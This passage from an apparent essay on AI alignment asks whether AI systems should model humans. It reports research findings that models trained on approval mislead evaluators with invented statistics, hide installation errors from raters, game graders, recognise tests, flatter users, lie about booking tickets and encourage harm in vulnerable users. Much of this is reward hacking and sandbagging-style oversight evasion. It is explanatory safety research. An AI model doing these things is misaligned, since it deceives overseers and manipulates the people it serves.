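Experiments are more encouraging than the worst-case theorems. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated the role of chance or cared too much about the near future. These simulated people moved through small grid worlds, where they could choose a safe stopping point or a better but riskier goal. The experiments also used Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In all of these experiments, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

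They then collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program learned to imitate the group, and Hong and colleagues gradually mixed its behaviour into a model of a near-perfect player. As the model became more like the real players, the system estimated more accurately where they were trying to land.

This is good evidence that nothing terrible happens as the model improves in that particular way. But the system had only one number to infer, the position of the landing pad, and the researchers improved the model by adding the right answer to it. In practice, designers have to improve a human model without knowing which changes would make it more accurate.

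The choice of model can matter more than how irrational people are. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared systems that knew which bias a simulated person had with systems that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. In randomly generated environments and a driving task, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more harm than the differences between biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. A system that treats her as Boltzmann-rational infers that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one, or more.

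Researchers have therefore built more realistic models, including models of people who are especially impatient about the near future or dislike risk. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect such work to reduce errors but never to remove them, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Other researchers have tried to learn people's biases from data and found this hard without prior knowledge, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests.

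### How optimisation raises the standard

Because of Goodhart's law, a human model that describes people fairly well may still be too inaccurate for a powerful system to optimise.

One of the simplest ways to optimise against a human model is best-of-$n$ selection. A language model writes $n$ answers to a question, and a reward model picks the best. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as $n$ grows. Since collecting enough human ratings would have been very expensive, they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to predict its ratings. They found that the true quality of the chosen answers followed a curve of the form

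$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the language model's ordinary ones, so it measures how strong the selection is. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann model. Quality rises with $d$ until it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, then falls. At $d = \alpha/\beta$, the selected answers are no better than ordinary ones.

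For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, quality peaks at about 43 answers, and the benefit is gone by about 180,000. If a better reward model halved $\beta$, the peak would be twice as high and would come at about 180,000 answers.

So the same reward model can be good enough for choosing among 40 answers and useless for choosing among a great many more. An AGI that designs a transit system might effectively search through far more plans than that. Its designers would need either a much better human model or a limit on how hard the system optimises. They would also have to notice when quality starts to fall, which is difficult because the reward model's own score keeps rising. In the experiment, the true ratings came from another model. Human judgement is messier, so the same curve may not hold exactly for people.

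### Predicting people and understanding them

Models that predict human behaviour have improved quickly. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur in *Nature*, an existing language model that they trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. In almost all of the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. Critics doubted that it worked anything like a human mind.

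For a safe AGI, the gap between people's choices and their actual preferences matters more. A perfect predictor of the commuter would give the tram a 73% chance every morning, and this figure is the same whether she likes trams or is stuck in a habit. (It would also guess wrong on 27% of mornings, so a raw error rate is a poor measure of how good such a model is.)

Better prediction does help indirectly. If a model predicts that people will choose a different pension when the same options appear in another order, this is a strong hint that some of their choices are mistakes. It counts as a hint only because most people would agree that the order shouldn't matter, which is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought a system would need.

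### When a rough model is enough

A system with a rough human model can avoid many of these failures if it takes the model's faults into account. Suppose a system planning the commuter's route assigns a 70% chance to her having no habit and a 30% chance to her having one worth 1.5. On average, the tram is then worth $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ more than the bus. If the system could find out first, it would choose the bus when she had the habit, and its average gain would rise to 0.7. So it should be willing to give up to 0.15 to find out. A system that was certain she had no habit would assign no value to checking.

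Watching her take the tram for another year wouldn't change the 70% figure, because both explanations fit that behavior equally well. The system would learn more if she moved to another city, where her old habit might not apply. If she then took the tram only 38% of the time, a habit would look much more likely.

This kind of caution works only if the system gives the right possibility some probability. If it gives habits a probability of zero, no evidence will raise that probability. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a wrong model of what people want can lead a system to make disastrous decisions with high confidence, and they think it can be better for the system to stay nearly agnostic. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned reward functions carefully, combining them with other sources of information, and using methods designed to tolerate errors in the reward.

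A rough model is good enough when a system chooses among a few ordinary options, people's preferences are strong, and someone can reverse a bad decision. A route planner that suggests three ways to work needs only a rough model of what commuters like. If it ranks the routes wrongly, commuters can pick another one.

The advice to model humans very well makes much more sense for a powerful system that searches an enormous range of plans and carries out the best one with little chance of correction. Its model would need to be accurate about unusual plans as well as familiar ones, and to separate what people want from what they tend to choose. No existing theorem guarantees such a model under realistic conditions.

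But a designer could also make the system less ambitious, for example by limiting how widely it searches or having it ask before it does anything drastic. This weakens the premise that a middling human model is the worst choice, since a middling model that estimates its own uncertainty accurately may be safer than a more accurate but overconfident one. Those estimates would still be hard to verify, because the most important errors may be ones that the designers did not anticipate and the system does not account for.

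## How human models weaken the checking of outputs

A designer who can't guarantee that a human model is accurate can still have people check the system's outputs before anyone acts on them. Kumar and Garrabrant's first argument against human models is that such models make this check less informative.

In the transit example, the AGI's builders think they have probably solved the safety problems. They run the system in a sandbox (a closed test environment) on data about an invented city, then on data about stranger invented cities to see whether it copes with unfamiliar conditions. Its transit designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other supporting evidence. The builders must then decide whether to run the system on the real city's data and build what it proposes.

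According to *Thoughts on Human Models*, reviewers should be more willing to go ahead with a design if the system that produced it doesn't model humans. Such a system has no direct way to aim at the reviewers' approval, so if they like its design, the design is probably good. A system that does model humans may have aimed partly at good transit and partly at the reviewers' approval, and its supporting evidence is open to the same doubt. A system that had learned perfectly that people don't want to be fooled would respect that preference, but reviewers who counted on this would be relying on what the system had learned about human preferences, which is the part that most needs checking.

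Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want an independent audit, in which outputs are checked against a judgement that the system has not been fitted to. Their demand for low mutual information between outputs and verdicts is slightly too broad, because competent verdicts should depend on the quality of the design and so will be related to the outputs anyway. The audit is undermined specifically by the system's information about reviewers' mistakes, such as a tendency to favour attractive maps.

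### What a pass is worth

Suppose 20% of the system's designs are good, and good designs pass review 90% of the time. If bad designs pass only 5% of the time, the chance that a design which passes is good is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 82\%$$

Now suppose the system knows what reviewers like, and 60% of its bad designs pass. By the same calculation, a design that passes now has only a 27% chance of being good, even though the reviewers are as careful as before and good designs are as common. The share of all designs that pass has also risen from 22% to 66%, which could easily look like progress.

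A human model may also raise the share of designs that are good. For example, a planner that can predict which passengers will refuse to change trains twice should design better routes. But the improvement has to be large to make up for the weaker check. If bad designs still pass 60% of the time, raising the share of good designs to 50% gives a design that passes only a 60% chance of being good. The share has to reach 75% before that chance returns to 82%.

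Even then, most of the builders' confidence would come from the 75%, since the review adds only seven percentage points. They can't work out that 75% from the pass rate, because a pass rate of 66% could mean that 20% of designs are good and reviewers are easily fooled, or that about 72% are good and reviewers are rarely fooled. To tell which is true, they need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the same reviewers.

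The 60% figure also assumes that the system uses what it knows about reviewers to win their approval. Architects usually know what the council likes, and many still design honestly. So the calculation shows how bad things could get if the system aims at approval, but not how likely that is.

### In-loop and outer-loop optimisation

Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. If reviewers find a flaw in a sandbox design, the builders will probably reject it, debug the system and try again. Over several rounds, this favours systems whose flaws reviewers don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation, because the builders select from outside the system. In-loop optimisation happens when the system adjusts its own outputs to suit a model of what people approve of.

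Rejection alone is less harmful than it sounds. If the builders scrapped each failed system and started afresh, with the same 20% chance of a good design, the first design to pass would still have an 82% chance of being good, however many attempts it took. The harm comes mainly from debugging. If a design has ten faults and reviewers can see six of them, the builders will fix those six and approve a design with four faults left. (Starting afresh fails too if the builders can't produce a good design at all. At a 5% pass rate for bad designs, there is about an even chance that one gets through within 14 attempts.)

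Kumar and Garrabrant consider outer-loop pressure weaker and less worrying. A team might go through a dozen rounds of debugging, while a system could test millions of candidate designs against its model of the reviewers. In the exam analogy, the audit is the exam, and outer-loop pressure is like a resit. A student who studies the material and fails learns only which answers lost marks. Her second mark is a slightly worse guide to her knowledge than her first, but still much better than that of a student who practised on past papers every evening.

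The difference is a matter of degree, though, and depends on how a project works. If developers run thousands of automated audits and retrain the system after each batch, their outer loop could exert nearly as much pressure as an inner one. The experiments on best-of-$n$ selection suggested that selecting more strongly for an imperfect judge's approval can eventually reduce quality.

### Predicting the answer people would give

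In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Paul Christiano described a version of this problem for systems that answer questions. He imagined an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers her questions, such as why Alice just wired her $1,000. People supply the training answers, but only for questions they can answer reliably.

At least two policies would do well in this training. Christiano calls one the intended policy, under which the system honestly reports what it knows. Under the other, the "instrumental policy", it predicts what a human would say. The two policies agree when people know the answer, but they can differ on harder questions. Suppose the system buys a company's shares because it has inferred that executives are in secret merger talks. Under the intended policy it tells its owner about the talks, while under the instrumental policy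 it gives the explanation that a person unaware of them would have given.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest on how to get AI systems to report what they know, illustrates the difference with a diamond on a pedestal. Someone removes the diamond but leaves the camera image unchanged. A "human simulator" reports that the diamond is still there, because a person looking at the image would think so. A "direct translator" reports that it is gone. A direct translator distinguishes cases that look identical to a person, so one proposal was to reward systems whose answers vary more, but answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to the truth.

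Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. One is that people get some of the training answers wrong. If 30 out of 1,000 answers are wrong, an honest system matches the other 970, while a system that perfectly predicts people's answers matches all 1,000. Training therefore favours prediction over honesty in the cases where people are wrong.

The other reason is that an AI whose job involves predicting people can reuse that ability to answer questions. To answer honestly, it has to learn to translate its own picture of the world into human language, which may be harder. In Christiano's illustration, which uses invented numbers, predicting people's answers might take 1,000 bits to specify on top of a shared model of the world, and honest translation 10,000. If training strongly favours simple solutions, it would then produce an AI that predicts people's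 answers. Nobody knows what the real numbers are, or how strongly training favours simplicity in this sense.

The second reason depends on the system having a human model. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano noted the connection to Kumar and Garrabrant's post, although he preferred methods that would work even if the system understood people well. The first reason is more general, because a system scored by a faulty program can learn to exploit the faults without knowing anything about people. Christiano also used the term "instrumental policy" for any policy of gaming the training score, whatever produces that score.

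In Christiano's experience, many optimistic machine-learning researchers expect to find a way to make capable models report their beliefs honestly. Many alignment researchers doubt that this can work at all. Christiano proposed a training method that might remove the advantage of predicting people. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which grew out of work with him, identified many problems with the method and could patch only some of them.

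### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether training on human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), leads models to mislead people. The experiment is now about two years old and used small models.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with a reward model that predicted evaluations of such arguments, and separately with a reward model that predicted users' general preferences between chatbots. In another task, a model wrote Python programs. The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers in three minutes each, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs in ten minutes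 each.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

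Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs became barely more correct. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were less accurate than random guessing. If the reviewers in the transit example approved bad designs at the rates in the table's last row, the chance that an approved design was good would fall from 43% to 32%.

The trained models had become more persuasive. In one case a model invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on a few tests of their own. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

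In the programming experiment, the model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. No reward model predicted people's ratings, so the result is not direct evidence about human models. People were misled because they relied on similar tests; in a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. So a system trained on a purely automatic score can also weaken an audit if the score and the auditors miss the same errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

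The question-answering results are closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant feared, since the reward models there did predict people's judgements. But the model being trained might still have found by trial and error that confident statistics earn reward, without representing the reader who finds them convincing.

The results are also in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected these problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They did not rerun the others. For now, the table is weak evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people, though the method is a good way to measure it.

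Later work points in the same direction with different measurements. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating after RLHF, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. In a benchmark that simulates a marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. The experiment doesn't show whether the paltering depends on knowing how people draw conclusions, as it appears to, or comes from a habit of choosing flattering facts.

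### Raters who see only part of what happens

People can also approve bad work because they never see what went wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this with a simple example in which an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer and a human rater sees only the log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The rater then has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the program.

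In an invented example, the rater gives a score of −1 to a failure she can see, 0 to not trying, and −4 to a failure the assistant has hidden. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, she gives the log an expected score of −0.4. Hiding a failure therefore scores higher than showing it, even though she likes a hidden failure least. The incentive to hide failures disappears only if she puts the chance above 25%.

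Lang and colleagues proved a more general result. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average value of a way of behaving $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the value it appears to have to the rater. If $E^+$ is the average amount by which she overestimates it and $E^-$ the average amount by which she underestimates it, then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Training on her ratings maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. If the resulting behaviour looks better to her than the best behaviour but is actually worse, then $E^+ - E^-$ must have increased. So she either overestimates the system more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less. In the second case, the system has sacrificed too much performance to make a good impression, which they call overjustification. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard she has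 worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

The theorem assumes that what happens fully determines what the rater sees, but not that the system knows anything about her. An assistant can learn by trial and error that discarding error messages raises its score, and it would learn to do the same if a program scored it from the same log. The result is therefore evidence about the pressure to please a scorer, whether human or program.

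A better human model helped in this setting. Ordinary RLHF treats raters as if they saw everything. When Lang and colleagues gave the training procedure a correct account of what a simulated rater believed, it found the best behaviour in three of four toy cases where the ordinary method had failed, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. The fourth case failed because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden errors, so the procedure couldn't learn from the ratings how much the rater minded hiding. This gives some support to Kumar and Garrabrant's advice to model people very well, if at all. But Lang and colleagues knew exactly what the simulated rater believed, which they wouldn't with real raters.

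Lang and colleagues also describe a rater who could not be misled, a case they call unrealistic. She would know exactly how the system behaves in every situation and reason perfectly about it, so she could judge it correctly even without a log.

### Helpful systems that withhold information

The system in that example hides errors because its goal differs from the rater's. But a system with exactly the same goal as its user may also hide things from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the user and the assistant each see only part of the situation.

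Sharing a goal often makes the assistant more open. In one example, the assistant's installation succeeds half the time, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 if the installation succeeded and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so she shouldn't run it. With a log, she can run it only after a success and gain 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on and reveals its errors.

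But Emmons and colleagues found three reasons for an assistant to hide information:

- It knows something the user doesn't and has no other way to tell her. If only the assistant can see which software versions will work on her computer, it should remove the others from her list.
- It wants to learn what she prefers. It might disguise one of two similar machines as a different type to see which she picks, and use her choice in later decisions.
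- She makes more mistakes when she has more information.

The first incentive disappears if the assistant can send the user unlimited messages without taking any time or effort from either of them, and the second disappears if the user can also message the assistant this way. In practice, messages take time to read, and people misunderstand them.

The third incentive doesn't depend on either side having private information. Suppose a user must choose between two command options, one worth nothing and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. She would learn which option is better and by how much from a long manual, but only which is better from a short summary. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, she chooses less reliably when the difference is small. She gains about 3.86 on average with the manual and about 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant should give her the summary.

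The gain is tiny, and it depends on the Boltzmann model accurately describing how people make mistakes. But unlike in the example of the hidden error messages, the assistant here uses knowledge of human judgement directly. It withholds the manual because it can predict how she will respond to it.

An auditor who finds that a system has left something out can't conclude from this that it is working against people. Even a system that shares people's goals may provide a poor record for an audit. Emmons and colleagues speak of interference rather than deception because a user who knows the assistant's policy can allow for what it hides. Auditors would do better to collect a full record that the assistant cannot edit, even if users prefer its summaries.

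### Sycophancy

Language models trained on human feedback tend toward sycophancy, agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found, in a dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic, that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. Training language models to score well on models of those preferences sometimes made their answers less truthful.

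In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later explained that the update had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had released it after good results in standard tests and user trials, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. User ratings had helped shape the model, so testing whether users liked it was not an independent check on that training. The expert testers came closer to providing one.

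Sycophancy is good evidence that optimising for approval can produce answers people like for the wrong reasons. It is much weaker evidence about detailed human models, since users often state their opinions in the question and a system can agree with them without modelling why they hold them. Flattery this simple is also fairly easy to notice, as OpenAI's users did within days. A system that could predict which kinds of flattery people miss would be harder to audit.

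### Recognising a test

The transit system's builders test it on invented cities, which works only if the system behaves the same way in the real city. A system that can tell when it is being tested could produce careful designs during the tests and different ones afterwards.

Language models can often distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that, given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. A model has to recognise a test before it can adjust its behaviour to suit it, though recognising one doesn't mean it will behave differently.

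*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) looked at what models do with such suspicions. It examined models from the lineage of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. When these models could run commands on a computer, they often considered looking for traces of whatever was grading them, and sometimes did. They also did more "metagaming" (reasoning about the test and what its designers want instead of about the task) later in their reinforcement learning than earlier. GPT-5.5, a newer model, did less of it than the late-stage o3 models, so metagaming doesn't necessarily increase with each generation.

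Searching for a grader's files requires no knowledge of human judgement, since the grader may be a program. A model that has never read human text could probably also notice that an invented city's data are too regular. But the models often also considered what an evaluation might be testing, and switched between competing ideas of what was wanted from them. A model without much knowledge of people would find it harder to reason in this way about the purposes of the people who wrote the test.

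### How much the argument counts

Shah gave the audit argument only slight weight in his response to the 2019 post, and the evidence so far partly supports him. Without a human model, systems can still learn to exploit a log, a set of simple tests or a grading program, so avoiding human models would leave much of the problem in place. It would mainly prevent a system from working out what a new reviewer would overlook before that reviewer had scored it.

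Auditors can also add checks that don't rely on people's impressions. In the transit example, they could run an approved design through an independent simulation of journey times. Suppose good designs pass the simulation 90% of the time and bad ones 5% of the time, and that its errors are independent of the reviewers'. If the reviewers approve 60% of bad designs, a design that passes both checks still has an 87% chance of being good. If the system has trained against the same simulator and bad designs pass it 60% of the time too, that chance falls to 36%.

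So a human model does much more damage where human judgement is the only available check than where someone can measure the result, as with journey times or the strength of a bridge. A city can simulate how long its residents will wait for a train, but it mostly has to ask people whether a new line would divide a neighbourhood. A system with a good model of those people may already be able to predict which drawing will reassure them.

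## How human models could make failures worse

No audit catches every fault, so designers also have to consider how much harm an undetected fault could do. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that a faulty system is more dangerous if it knows about people.

Even a team with a complete and correct theory of safe AGI could make an ordinary coding mistake. A bug changes how the system's behaviour depends on what it knows, in ways nobody planned. A bug in a system that knows only about steel and concrete can misdirect only that knowledge, but if the system also knows what people want and fear, the bug can misdirect that too. Kumar and Garrabrant want every design close to the intended one to be safe, because a team may build one of those by accident.

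The argument is that human models make the very worst outcomes more likely, not that they cause more bugs. A good human model may even prevent some failures, such as misread intentions. Suppose a system without a human model has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and 1% of such faults turn it against people. The chance of the worst outcome is then 0.1%. If a human model halves the chance of a fault to 5%, but 10% of faults now turn the system against people, the chance of the worst outcome rises to 0.5%. Whether fewer faults justify that added risk depends on how much worse the worst outcome is than an ordinary failure.

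### Values with the wrong sign

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a team that tries to give an AGI one limited task but builds it so badly that it pursues some objective without limit. They would prefer that objective to be abstract, like solving puzzles, rather than close to what people care about. Their toy example of such a mistake is an objective with a plus sign where there should be a minus.

A puzzle solver with a reversed objective would try to leave puzzles unsolved. It could still be dangerous, because a system that pursues any goal without limit may take resources that people need, but it wouldn't be trying to make people suffer. A system built to maximize an accurate measure of human well-being would, if its objective were reversed, look for whatever makes people worst off, and a more accurate measure would make it better at finding what does.

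Something similar happened on a small scale during the research behind OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text in a positive tone. People chose the best of four continuations, and their choices trained a reward model. Training then maximised

$$r - kD$$

where $r$ is the predicted rating, $D$ is how far the text departs from what the original model would write, and $k$ is the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps the model writing natural language.

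While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The reward in the code probably already included the penalty, so reversing it gave $-r + kD$, which favours text that is both badly rated and unnatural. Reversing the penalty again changed this to $-r - kD$, which favours badly rated text in natural language. The table shows the difference using made-up ratings and distances, with $k = 0.1$.

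| Continuation | $r$ | $D$ | Intended: $r - kD$ | All reversed: $-r + kD$ | Rating reversed: $-r - kD$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 40 | −5.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| Fluent and offensive | −3 | 5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The intended objective picks the cheerful text, and reversing everything picks gibberish. Only the last column picks the fluent, offensive text.

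OpenAI had told its raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that it did this however innocent the opening was. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only once it had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop the training, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any factory worker stop the production line.

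This is good evidence for a narrow version of the claim. The bug was bad because the system contained information about what people dislike and could write fluently enough to produce it. But that information was in the objective itself. A transit-planning system might predict how far passengers will walk but be scored only on journey times. If its objective were reversed, it would design the slowest network it could. That would be bad for passengers, but the design would not be based on what they fear most.

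An objective with its sign flipped can also be dangerous without containing a human model. An engineering system that minimized strength instead of maximizing it would design bridges that collapse. A human model in the objective mainly makes the worst possible outcome worse, because the system can then search for any kind of harm rather than just one.

A complete reversal is also about the easiest fault to notice, and a single rater looking at GPT-2's output would have noticed it. A partial reversal could be harder to catch. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that reward models came to prefer harmful answers to general questions after further training on only 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers. A control group trained on pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer one marked as better, showed no such change. Language models trained on the same 1,000 pairs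 were much less affected. In the reward models, bad data from one field had an effect similar to a reversed sign on questions well outside that field.

Designers can limit this kind of damage by recording less about what people hate. Yudkowsky's suggestion of giving all very bad outcomes the same label would have helped with GPT-2. If raters had given explicit text the same low mark as gloomy text, the reversed objective would not have favored the explicit text. But a correctly working system would also have less incentive to prioritize avoiding the worst outcomes.

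### Learning whom to manipulate

A faulty system could do serious harm while pursuing almost any aim, even one not opposed to what people want, if people were in its way. It could break into supposedly secure systems, hide its intentions or manipulate people. Kumar and Garrabrant think a good model of human psychology would make all of this much easier, because the system could infer which mistakes people make, which loopholes they overlook and how they would react to its behaviour.

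*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) shows, in an early experiment, how ordinary training can lead a model to single out vulnerable people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. Most users rewarded sound advice, but "gameable" users rewarded encouragement. Each user had a background description, which for gameable users implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the therapist.

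Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language then showed no difference from the original model. Reading a sample of conversations might not reveal the problem either, since 30 conversations chosen at random would have about a 55% chance of including no gameable users.

The usual remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data hardly reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up to 75% of the data. In another setting, the model learned to lie about whether it had booked a user's ticket. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter out bad conversations, the lying stopped, but the model began steering users away from booking at all. When they had a therapy model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice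 as good for the user.

The model probably didn't need to understand people very well to do this. The results held even when the descriptions didn't say that gameable users were gullible, so the model may have just learned to associate one type of description with one type of reward. This suggests that even a crude human model can be unsafe, since crude information was enough for targeted harm when training rewarded that harm.

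But Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate its answers. It can exploit weaknesses annotators share on average, but it can't pick out the most vulnerable one. Withholding information about individuals therefore gives some protection even when the model has learned a lot about people in general. The experiment had no real users, and more capable models may behave differently, so it is better evidence that such targeting is possible than of how often it happens.

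### How much knowing the individual adds

Experiments with real people suggest that knowing about the individual adds fairly little to persuasion on average. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. Some models received the participant's initial view and reasons for holding it. Others were trained using a method that also drew on details such as age, gender and party.

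| Change to the model | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model for persuasion (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

No method of personalisation added more than one point. For comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points. Some prompts based on psychological theories did worse than that instruction, including one that told the model to appeal to the participant's moral values.

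The 0.43 points measure what extra personal details added to systems that already had a lot of information about people, not everything that human models contribute. The reward model in the table was also a human model, though mostly of people in general. It learned from more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind, and then chose the best of at least 12 replies. (It added much less to the leading commercial models, about 0.63 points on average.) Every model in the experiment had also been trained on human text, and could infer things about participants from what they wrote during the conversation.

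Later experiments suggest that AI is more persuasive than people mainly because it provides more information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 percentage points and wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

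The human persuaders said that in most of their conversations they relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

If this is how AI persuades people, leaving out knowledge of individuals would give little protection. A transit planner that could fluently write 40 claims in favour of its design might persuade a council while knowing nothing about its members. However, it would still need some knowledge of people to write fluently. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not test personalisation in these experiments.

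The effects extended beyond survey answers to real donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months the researchers could detect no effect on a new donation decision. Even so, a faulty system may only need to persuade someone for long enough to get them to approve a plan they can't reverse.

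Other studies of personalisation have had mixed results. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes one experiment in which GPT-4, given demographic information about its human opponents, out-persuaded them in roughly two-thirds of trials, and another in which matching messages to people's profiles added little on average. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation.

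In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals written for the right kind of person raised more than generic appeals in one study but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A system whose guesses about people are bad enough may therefore be less effective at manipulating them than a system with no model of them, which bears on the earlier question of whether a middling human model is the most dangerous kind.

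Intimate information might be more useful for persuasion than demographics. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argue with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size. When the chatbot had these signals, people moved 0.57 points further towards its position on a seven-point scale. They moved towards it in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% without. But the chatbot received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it only when it had the signals, so the study can't separate the effect of the signals from that of the instructions. The chatbot also asked fewer questions in those conversations, and Wei and colleagues couldn't tell whether this had made it more persuasive. With so few participants, the result mainly justifies a larger study.

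Averages may also be the wrong thing to measure. If personal information added 20 points for 2% of people and nothing for anyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, about what the largest experiment found. There is no evidence that the gains were distributed like this. But a system might need to manipulate only one of its overseers to get past them, so its designers should consider the most susceptible person as well as the typical one.

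### Two incidents in 2026

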